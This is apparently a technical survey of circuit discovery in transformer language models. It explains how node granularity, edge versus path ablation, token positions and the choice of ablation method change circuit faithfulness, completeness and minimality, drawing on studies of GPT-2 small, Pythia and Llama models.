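| Complement completeness | Yes | Yes |
| Knockout completeness | Yes | No |
| Subset minimality | Yes | No |
| Local minimality | No | No |
| Cardinal minimality | No | No |

Faithfulness is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit at once, and complement completeness by ablating the whole circuit at once. Neither ablation splits a coarse node, so each score is the same in both graphs.

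For knockout completeness, every set K that one can ablate in the coarse graph corresponds to a set in the fine graph, so a circuit that passes for all the fine sets also passes for all the coarse ones. The converse is false, as the three-node model that needs A and either B1 or B2 shows. The circuit {A, B1} is not knockout-complete in the fine graph because it omits the backup, B2. If A and B1 are merged into one node, D, the only sets K are the empty set and {D}. The circuit and the model both work when K is empty, and both fail when D is ablated. The circuit is therefore knockout-complete in the coarse graph, although it still omits B2.

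Subset minimality carries over from the fine graph to the coarse one, because every removal possible in the coarse graph is also possible in the fine graph. It does not carry over from coarse to fine. In the XOR network with v1 and v2 merged into p, the circuit {p, v3} is subset-minimal. In the original graph, the same circuit is {v1, v2, v3}, which is not subset-minimal because it contains the smaller faithful circuit {v1}.

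Local minimality concerns only the removal of single elements, and a single element in one graph may be several in another, so a locally minimal circuit can stop being so when nodes are merged or split. In the original XOR network, {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal, but merging v2 and v3 into u gives {v1, u}, from which one can remove u. Merging v1 with the useless node v6 gives a node that is a locally minimal circuit by itself, but after splitting it, one can remove v6. A circuit that passes Wang and colleagues' test can also fail after merging or splitting. The circuit {A, −1, +1} passes until its two constants are merged, and the merged node of v1 and v6 passes until it is split.

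The first kind of failure occurs only when parts cancel or otherwise interfere. If faithfulness is monotone in the fine graph, meaning that adding elements never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. A circuit that is locally minimal in the fine graph is then locally minimal in the coarse graph too. Splitting a node can therefore no longer hide unnecessary parts, though it can still reveal them.

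A circuit can lose cardinal minimality when nodes outside it are merged, because merging changes how many nodes the alternatives contain. Suppose a model can produce a behaviour through nodes a and b together, or through c, d and e together. The smallest circuit is {a, b}. If the analyst merges c, d and e into one node, that node alone becomes the smallest circuit. Splitting it again makes {a, b} the smallest. Both circuits are subset-minimal in both graphs.

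Ablating a node is not always equivalent to ablating all its parts. In resample ablation, a coarse node's replacement activation comes from one alternative prompt. If the node is split and its parts take their replacements from different prompts, the combined activation may be one that no single prompt would produce. Merging token positions causes a similar problem for mean ablation, because one average over all positions differs from a separate average for each position.

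These rules are a reason to test knockout completeness and subset minimality in the finest graph available, since a positive result there also holds in every coarser graph that can express the circuit. But the tests quickly become impractical as the graph gets finer. Splitting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit into neurons gives 1,664 elements and raises the number of subsets from about 67 million to more than 10^500.

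### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

Instead of choosing one node size in advance, Haider and colleagues search at several sizes at once. They learn masks, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for edges, but give one to every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron in GPT-2 small. Each mask m blends a node's values for the original prompt and for a corrupted version that calls for a different answer:

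h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupted.

Training adjusts about 55,000 masks together. If a block ends up off, Haider and colleagues also switch off everything inside it.

Haider and colleagues' search took less than six minutes. Searching over edges at this scale would be much harder, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. About 55,000 nodes form 1.5 billion pairs.

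They compared their circuits with those from other methods, including Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning. The IOI results show how much circuit size depends on what one counts.

| IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Haider and colleagues | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads kept | 34 of 144 | 82 of 144 |
| MLP blocks kept | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Hidden MLP neurons kept | 26% | 100% |
| Edges kept | 6.3% | 5.2% |
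| Prompts with the right name ahead | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.466 | 0.169 |

Cardinal minimality also depends on the unit of counting. Haider and colleagues' circuit has less than half as many heads and MLP blocks as the comparison circuit, but more edges. Part of the difference comes from how they converted the circuits. To count edges in their own circuit, they assumed all the remaining nodes were fully connected. To count nodes in the comparison circuit, they removed a node only if it was cut off from the rest of the circuit. When they also pruned edges in one of their IOI circuits, the share of edges fell from 6.6% to 2.9%, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. A circuit with few edges can still involve most of the nodes. One they found with attribution patching had 3.3% of the edges but 116 of the 144 heads, and it got every test prompt wrong.

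Wang and colleagues had left all the MLP blocks running in IOI, but Haider and colleagues kept only those in layers 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 and 11 and removed the other six. In four of the layers where they kept the MLP block, they kept no attention heads. They conclude that MLP blocks perform much of the computation in IOI.

They also write that most MLP blocks are essential for IOI, whereas most can be removed for the task of choosing a later year. Their block counts do not support this contrast, since both circuits keep six of the 12 blocks. The difference appears only at the level of neurons, where the IOI circuit keeps 26% of the hidden MLP neurons and the later-year circuit keeps 9%.

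In the six blocks that the IOI circuit keeps, 47% of the hidden neurons are removed. A circuit made of whole blocks would therefore contain thousands of neurons that the task doesn't need, even if removing any one block broke the circuit. Haider and colleagues describe the effect of removing such neurons as negligible. In IOI, that is true of accuracy, which measures only whether the right name scores above the wrong one. But the KL divergence is almost three times that of the Edge Pruning circuit, so a stricter threshold might have kept some of the neurons. The evidence for a negligible effect is better in the later-year task, where the two methods have almost the same KL divergence (0.048 and 0.044) and Haider and colleagues keep only nine heads.

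The method also works on larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the IOI circuit keeps 9% of the heads but 72% of the MLP blocks. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, five runs with different random starting points kept very similar sets of heads. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but all five runs used the same graph and the same kind of ablation.

### A separate node for every token position

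Most automated methods treat a head as one node for the whole prompt, so an edge in the circuit is included at every position, and information moves between positions inside the head's node. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, instead give each head and MLP block a separate node at every token position. They represent movement between positions with crossing edges, which connect a head at one position to the same head at later positions through its queries, keys and values.

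Splitting nodes by position makes the graph much larger. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the split graph has about 593,000 edges when the indirect object is the first name in the prompt and 585,000 when it is the second. The graph with merged positions has about 32,500.

Haklay and colleagues describe two ways in which merging positions can distort an edge's importance. The first is cancellation. An edge with attribution scores of 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below an edge with scores of 1 and 3. The second is overestimation, in which an edge with a small effect at many positions outranks one with a larger effect at a single position. For example, an edge with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 0.

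Cancellation and overestimation both occur in GPT-2 small. For IOI, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges once with cancellation and once without, and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, while lists made in the same way from different samples of prompts differed in only 3.9%. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

A score of 0 may be accurate in the merged graph, although Haklay and colleagues call the merged ranking incorrect. Removing the edge there means removing it at both positions, and the two effects cancel, just as the constants in node O do. The edge is unimportant as a whole but matters at each position, which the merged graph cannot show.

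Separate positions are hard to use when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. Their IOI schema has nine spans, including one for each mention of a name and one for a phrase such as "to the store". Each span acts as a single position in a shared graph. When they test a circuit on a prompt, they keep each chosen edge at every token in the relevant spans.

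Choosing a schema is therefore another decision about which nodes to merge, and it affects the result. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write some of the schemas. For the later-year task, one of these put all four digits of the starting year in a single span, whereas the researchers' own schema separated the century from the last two digits. With the single span, small circuits were less faithful but larger ones were more so. When Claude was also told which tokens most influenced the model being studied, it separated the digits too, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the researchers' schema. For IOI, the researchers had to analyse prompts with the two orders of names separately, because a single schema for both would have had to put the two names in the same span.

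Circuits that separated positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly by how often the circuit and the full model predicted the same next token. Smaller circuits were enough for IOI in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. For the later-year task, position-specific circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the others and were about as faithful.

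Some improvement was to be expected, because any circuit from the merged graph can also be represented in the finer graph by including each edge at every position. The smallest faithful circuit with separate positions therefore cannot be larger than the smallest one without them, if both are measured in the finer graph. The experiments show that the reduction in size is large and that a practical search method can find much of it.

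Finer graphs can also make the effect of circuit size harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues looked for the components behind a mistake Llama 3 8B makes on some prompts, where it follows a gender stereotype and matches a pronoun to the wrong profession. Some of the smaller circuits often picked the right profession, and adding edges brought back the biased answer. This effect was stronger when the graph separated positions. They suggest that some components influence both answers. If so, a small circuit taken from a biased model may not reproduce the bias.

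### Why percentages of edges are not comparable

Researchers often report the size of a circuit as a percentage of the graph. The same percentage can mean very different numbers of edges.

| Graph | Edges | 2% of the edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one input per head | Under 12,000 | Under 240 |
| GPT-2 small, separate queries, keys and values | About 32,500 | About 650 |
| The same, with separate token positions (IOI) | About 593,000 | About 11,900 |
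| Llama 3 8B, with separate token positions (IOI) | About 25.7 million | About 515,000 |

Edge counts are not comparable between merged and position-specific graphs, because each merged edge stands for a copy at every position. For a 15-token prompt, a circuit with 650 merged edges corresponds to at least 9,750 edges in the position-specific graph, or roughly 2% of the total. A position-specific circuit with 650 edges would make up only about 0.1%.

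The hand-found IOI circuit contains 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs and about 3% of the edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph. A longer prompt would add positions that the circuit does not use, which would lower the 1.1% without making the circuit any simpler.

To compare two circuits fairly, one has to draw both in the same graph and count the same elements. The safest choice is a graph that refines both original graphs, because it can express each circuit without adding anything. Even then, the result may depend on the refinement. For example, a circuit made of a single MLP block is smaller than a circuit of two heads if one counts components, but larger if one counts neurons, because the block has 3,072 in its hidden layer alone and the two heads have 128 in total.

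## Removing nodes, edges or whole paths

Two analysts who agree on the nodes of a graph can still test a circuit differently if one removes whole nodes and the other removes only the edges between them. An analyst can also remove a single path from the input to the output. Each kind of removal corresponds to a different computational graph of the same transformer, and a circuit's score can depend heavily on which graph the analyst uses.

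### Three drawings of one network

In the residual view, all components share one residual stream, as they do when the model runs. If an analyst replaces one component's output, every later component receives the changed total.

The edge counts given earlier use the factorised view, which has an edge from each component to every later one, with separate edges into a head's queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues justify these edges algebraically. Components read from the residual stream and write to it linearly, apart from a rescaling step, so one can multiply the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one. The product, which they call virtual weights, describes how the later component reads what the earlier one wrote.

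In this view, an analyst can replace what a component sends to one destination without changing what it sends to the others. The destinations then no longer share a single running total, so Bhaskar and colleagues store every earlier output separately and add up a different mixture for each component, which takes more memory.

The tree view separates every path from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, build it by copying. Whenever two components use the same output, each gets its own copy of the whole calculation behind it. Take a network with two components, f1 and f2, in sequence:

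y = f2(f1(x) + x) + f1(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path. The tree gives each appearance its own label:

y = f2(f1(x3) + x2) + f1(x1) + x0.

If all four labels stand for the same prompt, the result is the original output. To remove the path through f1 and then f2, the analyst sets x3 to a different prompt and leaves the other three unchanged. The output of f1 still reaches y directly, and f2 still receives the original x.

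A graph with n components in sequence has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 edges but 2^n paths, because a path can pass through or skip each component. The table counts the input and output as nodes. In its last two rows, heads have separate query, key and value inputs, and token positions are merged.

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components in sequence | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Three components in sequence | 5 | 10 | 8 |
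| Two attention layers with eight heads each | 18 | 257 | 625 |
| GPT-2 small | 158 | About 32,500 | About 2.7 × 10^22 |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) left paths out of their experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* because 10^22 paths are too many to test one at a time. Researchers who work with paths usually start from a specific hypothesis about which ones matter.

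### What each removal leaves running

A network with three components, f1, f2 and f3, is large enough to show how the removals differ.

| Removed part | Paths cut | Paths still running |
|---|---|---|
| Node f2 | The 4 that pass through f2 | 4 of 8 |
| Edge from f1 to f2 | The 2 that go from f1 straight to f2 | 6 of 8 |
| Path input → f1 → f2 → output | Only that one | 7 of 8 |

Ablating a node has the same effect as ablating every edge that leaves it, and ablating an edge has the same effect as ablating every path that uses it. Any circuit of nodes or edges can therefore be written as a set of paths, but some sets of paths can't be written as a circuit of nodes or edges. Suppose an analyst believes that only two paths matter: input → f1 → f2 → output and input → f2 → f3 → output. The smallest edge circuit that includes both has six edges, which also form two unwanted paths, input → f2 →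 output and input → f1 → f2 → f3 → output. A node circuit has to keep f1, f2 and f3, so it includes all eight paths from input to output.

A circuit can be minimal in nodes and still contain unnecessary edges. Suppose f1 and f2 both affect the output, but f2 reads a part of the stream that f1 never writes to. Both nodes are needed, but the edge between them can be removed. A node's outgoing edges act as its parts, so the rules for splitting nodes apply. If a circuit is subset-minimal in edges, it is also subset-minimal in nodes, but the converse does not always hold.

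Paths can also cancel, as the constants −1 and +1 did in the earlier toy model. If f1 outputs −x, the direct path and the path through f1 add up to x − x = 0. Replacing the input on the direct path alone with another prompt, x′, changes the sum to x′ − x, so that path looks important, and the same is true of the other path. Replacing the input on both gives x′ − x′ = 0 again, so the pair is unimportant. A circuit that keeps both paths can therefore be locally minimal without being subset-minimal.

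This result holds only if both paths use the same replacement prompt. With two different prompts, the sum would be x′ − x″, and the pair would look important too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a single replacement prompt for all removed paths, partly so that rewriting a node as a sum of smaller ones cannot make an unimportant node look important.

Researchers use the term "path patching" for different kinds of removal. Barez and colleagues use it for replacing the signal on one edge, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it for whole paths. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term, traced connections between attention heads and counted paths through MLP blocks as part of the connection. If f1 and f3 are heads and f2 is an MLP block, the connection from f1 to f3 includes both f1 → f3 and f1 → f2 → f3. Conmy and colleagues, whose graph separates these two paths, point out that the choice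 of connections defines what counts as a direct effect. A "direct" connection in the IOI circuit may therefore depend on MLP blocks that the circuit does not list.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) show that the extra precision helps isolate a component's direct effect. If only what MLP block 10 of GPT-2 small sends directly to the logits is replaced, any change in the output must come from that block and not from later components. To test whether attention layer 10 works through MLP block 10, one can replace both the path from that block directly to the logits and the path that first goes through MLP block 11 at the same time.

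### Testing a textbook explanation with paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used paths to test the standard account of induction in a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. On this account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position.

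They wrote the account as a set of paths into the model's two induction heads (15 paths for one example sentence) and ablated every other path into those heads. They scored the result by how closely its loss, a measure of prediction error, matched the original model's loss on each token. A score of 100% means an exact match, and 0% means the account does no better than ablating every path through the two heads.

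The 15 paths scored only 28.2%. Adding paths that carry the current or previous token through any of the first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then found that one of the induction heads also favors repeated words regardless of what came before them. Adding paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. Removing only whole heads could not have distinguished the last three versions, because they all use all eight first-layer heads.

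A high score would still not have shown that the set of paths was complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three are enough, so there are ten smallest circuits, all perfectly faithful. None is knockout-complete, because ablating one of a circuit's three voters leaves the circuit with two votes out of five, so it fails, while the full model still has four.

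### The IOI circuit tested by its edges

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they got their score of 87% by ablating nodes. All the connections among the 26 heads stayed on during the test, including many outside the circuit, such as the direct connections from the previous token heads to the name movers.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test but ablated every edge outside the circuit, and the scores rose substantially. When they also kept each edge only at its specified token positions, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score was well over 100%. The isolated circuit thus produced a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than GPT-2 small does. Edge ablation removes everything that node ablation does and more, so the extra edges must, on balance, have been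 reducing the logit difference. Faithfulness counts a deviation in either direction, so the circuit as drawn matched the model less closely than it had seemed to from the 87% score.

The treatment of token positions also affected the scores. For IOI, scores were consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ignored the specified positions. The pattern was different for the Python documentation circuit, which comes from a four-layer model without MLP blocks. Its discoverers had specified both edges and positions, but had tested it by ablating nodes without regard to position. When Miller and colleagues respected the positions, the scores were low, which suggests that the model does important work at positions the circuit leaves out. No simple correction converts one kind of score into another.

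An average can also hide large differences between prompts. With node ablation, scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large because they are ratios, and the denominator is close to zero when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability. Scores were also higher for prompts that mention the subject before the indirect object ("John and Mary") than for the reverse order.

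The percentage also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit with the second.

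They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They advise testing a circuit in the form in which it is stated, by ablating edges if it consists of edges and by distinguishing token positions if it specifies them. This removes the mismatch but leaves several other choices open, including what to replace the removed signals with.

### Turning node scores into edges

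The mismatch can also arise during the search for a circuit. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC, which removes edges, with two older methods that score nodes. To get edges from the older methods, they included every edge between two nodes with high enough scores.

Miller and colleagues point out that this conversion can make it impossible to rank the edges correctly. Two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not, as in the example where f2 ignores what f1 writes. A method that scores only nodes has no basis for excluding that edge. There can be many such edges, because 20 important nodes in different layers have up to 190 edges between them, even if each node has only one input. A node-based method may therefore perform poorly because of the conversion, not because it chose the wrong nodes. Miller and colleagues rewrote both methods to score edges directly before running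 their own comparison on transformers compiled from known programs.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The comparisons so far kept the circuit the same and changed the test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether repeated searches would return the same circuit when the graph, task and search method were fixed.

The researchers used five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The same rule applies to any words, so the researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task. They drew words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and added a control condition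 that samples from all four in proportion to frequency. All the words were lowercase, and word lengths were matched across bands.

The researchers ran ACDC on three independently drawn sets of words for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. Except in the smallest model, which is poor at the task, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. All 75 beat 100 random circuits of the same size. When the researchers ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six, so the circuits come close to perfect complement completeness.

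They were nonetheless very different from each other. Overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Pythia model | Edges in graph | Edges kept | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
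| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same frequency, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

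### Do the differences matter?

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this appearance phantom specialization because the circuits were largely interchangeable. A circuit did almost as well on conditions it had not been selected for (last two columns of the table). Circuits from separate runs on the same condition also worked equally well on each other's test prompts, although in the largest model only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs.

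Transfer was asymmetric. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

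On their own, the edges present in the circuits for all five conditions kept only 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in the four larger models. Redundancy would explain this pattern. In the earlier three-node model, for example, the circuits {A, B1} and {A, B2} share only A, which cannot do the task alone.

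The researchers also added the edges specific to one condition to this common core and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the added set probably included edges shared by several conditions, which one would expect to help all of them. The researchers define the added edges as those unique to a single condition, but the gains match the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges unique to one condition close almost none of that gap.

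A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for the home condition. It disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation also removed nearly all of the larger models' ability to do the task, so there was little performance left in which to detect an advantage.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that does not use circuits. The researchers transplanted the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into the run of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted target word at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

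A negative result of this kind is informative only if the method can find a real difference. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, one to copy from the prompt and the other to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. The first token of the prompt showed which rule to use. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

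The same search and tests now gave a different result. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. In a choice between the two rules' answers, a circuit was right more than 99% of the time on its own rule but 58% of the time on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these. Competing mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be much harder to separate.

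The study of subject-verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. Among the three frequency bands with matching word lengths, circuits did only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points better on their own band than on the others. The advantage was statistically reliable in one model.

Bhaskar and colleagues had obtained a similar result in CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model, on a task of evaluating logical expressions. They found one circuit for prompts with written instructions and another for prompts with worked examples, each with about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. The two circuits shared only 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, but each performed well on the other's prompts.

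### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of testing the same set of edges. Edge-level evaluation leaves only the selected edges intact. Source-level evaluation leaves all of a node's outgoing edges intact if at least one of them is selected, so it amounts to node ablation, the method Wang and colleagues used to get their 87%.

In the network with three components, a circuit might consist of the three edges in the path input → f1 → f3 → output. An analyst working at source level ablates only the two edges that leave f2 and keeps all the edges that leave the input, f1 and f3. The test of this three-edge circuit therefore runs with eight of the network's ten edges and four of its eight paths.

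In the Pythia models, the researchers applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was higher at source level than at edge level by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest (about 97% versus about 12%). This set of edges is known to be incomplete. The full circuits in the largest model had 88% accuracy at edge level, so their gap could not have exceeded 12 points. The 85-point gap shows that a circuit missing most of the connections it needs can still score nearly 100% on a source-level test.

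The researchers recommend reporting edge-level scores and treating source-level scores as an upper bound. This bound fails for the IOI circuit, where leaving the extra edges on lowered the score because, on balance, they pushed the output away from the right name. The two studies used different metrics (accuracy for copying and logit difference for IOI), but in general extra edges can help or hinder, so a source-level score may be too high or too low.

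### Uniqueness within one graph

All the circuits for a given Pythia model were found using the same graph, pruning threshold and kind of ablation, yet they differ, so fixing the graph does not determine the circuit. Faithfulness and complement completeness did not single one out either, since dozens of different circuits did well on both.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the greedy search. If a model has several routes to the same result, ACDC can remove any one of them while the others remain, and slight differences between prompts determine which one is left. To check this, they ranked the edges with a separate attribution method. Most of the edges found in only one condition (59–84%, depending on the model) ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, whereas edges found in all conditions ranked well above the cut-off.

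They distinguish three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, a graph with many equally good circuits, and a model that really contains several independent routes. Their results directly support the first two. They consider the third plausible but unproven, because proving it would require targeted ablations of different circuits.

The results also do not show how many minimal circuits there are. Bayat Makou and colleagues report minimality only as the percentage of edges kept, which does not establish that every remaining edge is needed. ACDC's greedy search does not guarantee subset minimality, so some of the variation may be superfluous edges that one run kept and another removed. Méloux and colleagues counted circuits exhaustively in toy networks, and their results make it likely that even a perfect search would find many good circuits.

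Bayat Makou and colleagues advise running the search at least three times, keeping the edges that most runs select, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before attributing a difference to separate mechanisms. For models with a billion parameters or more, they suggest at least five runs. Their 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, so they stopped at three runs.

Their graph merged token positions, so their conclusion that the mechanism is the same holds only at that level of detail. If rare and common words use the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit keeps the edge at both, and transfer looks better than it would in a position-specific graph. In a further check, the distribution of shared edges' importance across positions differed slightly more between conditions than between repeated runs.

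The graph also treats each head and MLP block as a single unit, so the same edge could carry different information in different conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that in IOI a head can keep its role across sentence templates while the signals inside it change completely. A graph whose nodes are heads would show no difference between those templates.

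## Which parts may be removed, and what replaces them

After drawing a graph and before testing a circuit, an analyst must decide which components the test may ablate (the removable set) and what to put in place of an ablated component's output. Either decision can change which circuits count as minimal or complete, even if the nodes and edges stay the same.

### Components that always stay on

Components outside the removable set run normally in every test, so neither ablating a circuit's complement nor testing the circuit for minimality can show whether they are needed. Calling a circuit complete means only that no other removable component matters while everything else keeps running.

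Wang and colleagues made only attention heads removable. When testing the circuit, they left MLP blocks, embeddings and layer normalisation running, so the IOI circuit is a claim about which heads matter while the MLP blocks are running. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang's team reasoned that IOI only requires moving information between tokens, which attention heads do. In separate early experiments, GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one MLP block other than the first, but not after losing all the later ones at once.

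In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) could remove any part of the model, including MLP blocks and individual weights, except the input embedding and the final conversion to logits. Their search for an IOI circuit kept all 12 MLP blocks. Haider and colleagues could also remove MLP blocks and kept only six, but they replaced removed outputs with values from another prompt, whereas Yu and colleagues replaced them with zero.

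Most circuit studies leave at least some of the following parts on.

| Part | Effect of leaving it on |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Every token's identity and position remain available |
| Biases | Constants in the weights still reach later components |
| Normalisation | Ablating one component can rescale the contributions of all the others |
| Attention patterns (in some methods) | The circuit does not have to explain why a head attends to a position |

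An analyst who keeps normalisation on can let the model recalculate the scale after each ablation or freeze the scale at its value in the intact run. Only freezing it prevents an ablation from changing the size of unrelated contributions.

A circuit can shrink without the network becoming any simpler if computation moves into parts that cannot be removed. Suppose three heads and an MLP block each contribute to a logit difference of 4, only the heads can be removed, and a faithful circuit must reproduce the full difference.

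| Version of the network | Contributions of the heads | Contribution of the MLP block | Smallest faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Three heads |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Two heads |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | One head |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | No heads |

In version 3, the one-head circuit gets perfect scores even though the head supplies only a quarter of the logit difference. The logit difference is still 3 with every head ablated, so faithfulness is (4 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 1 and complement completeness is (3 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 0. In version 4, both formulas give 0 / 0, so the scores are undefined.

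Reporting the logit difference with every removable part ablated would reveal the problem here, because the difference would only fall from 4 to 3. But a low value would not show that the parts that can't be removed are unimportant. If a removable head and a fixed MLP block depend on each other, ablating the head alone stops the behaviour, so the test doesn't reveal the MLP block's contribution.

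Suppose the analyst now makes the MLP blocks removable and adds all of them to the circuit. The faithfulness test runs the same network as before. Knockout completeness and subset minimality become stricter, so the circuit can lose either property through this change but cannot gain one. Completeness must now also hold when MLP blocks are among the ablated parts, and minimality now also requires every MLP block to be necessary.

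### What each replacement leaves in place

A component's output on a prompt x can be written as

h(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its mean over a reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the part that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation. It extends naturally to resampling, where x′ is the replacement prompt.

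| Ablation | Output becomes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | μ | Whatever is constant across the reference set |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′) | Whatever the two prompts share, plus information specific to x′ |

Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their mean rather than with zero, because later components may rely on the mean activation μ as a constant input and because zero ablation gave noisy results. They computed the mean over prompts with three different names. Every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the signal that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to compute. They also averaged separately within each sentence template, to preserve information about grammar.

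Resampling can introduce a wrong answer as well as remove the right one. Miller and colleagues tested a model on recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing, when they mean-ablated the whole model, but 0% when they resampled it, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation as the strictest test. They measured the cosine similarity between each edge's signals on original and altered prompts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For IOI, the average similarity was 0.943 with mean ablation and 0.996 with resampling, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. They conclude that edges removed by these two methods may still carry much of the information needed for the task. They also ran ACDC, which selects edges by resampling, and tested its IOI circuit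 with zero ablation. That circuit's accuracy was 51.6%, close to chance, while a circuit they selected with zero ablation scored 100% with a similar number of edges.

The similarity figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two prompts that differ only in a name should produce similar signals, and the small remaining difference may determine the answer. The collapse in accuracy shows that the ACDC circuit needs something from outside itself, but that could be general information about the sentence rather than information about which of the two names to choose.

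### A circuit that depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues examined this ambiguity in a network whose algorithm is known. The network, X-Proportion, is a tiny transformer that the compiler Tracr built from a written program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

The network has two layers with one head each, but it does not use the first attention layer or the second MLP block. The four relevant nodes are therefore the input, the first MLP block, the second-layer head and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to the head, and the program uses only the positional information on it.

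Zero ablation of this edge removes the head's positional information and makes the output wrong, so by this test the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the signal with the one from another input. Because the third position has the same positional code in every input, the head still receives the same positional information, so by this test the edge is unnecessary. Mean ablation could give either result. Averaging separately at each position would preserve the positional codes, but a single average over all positions would erase the differences between them.

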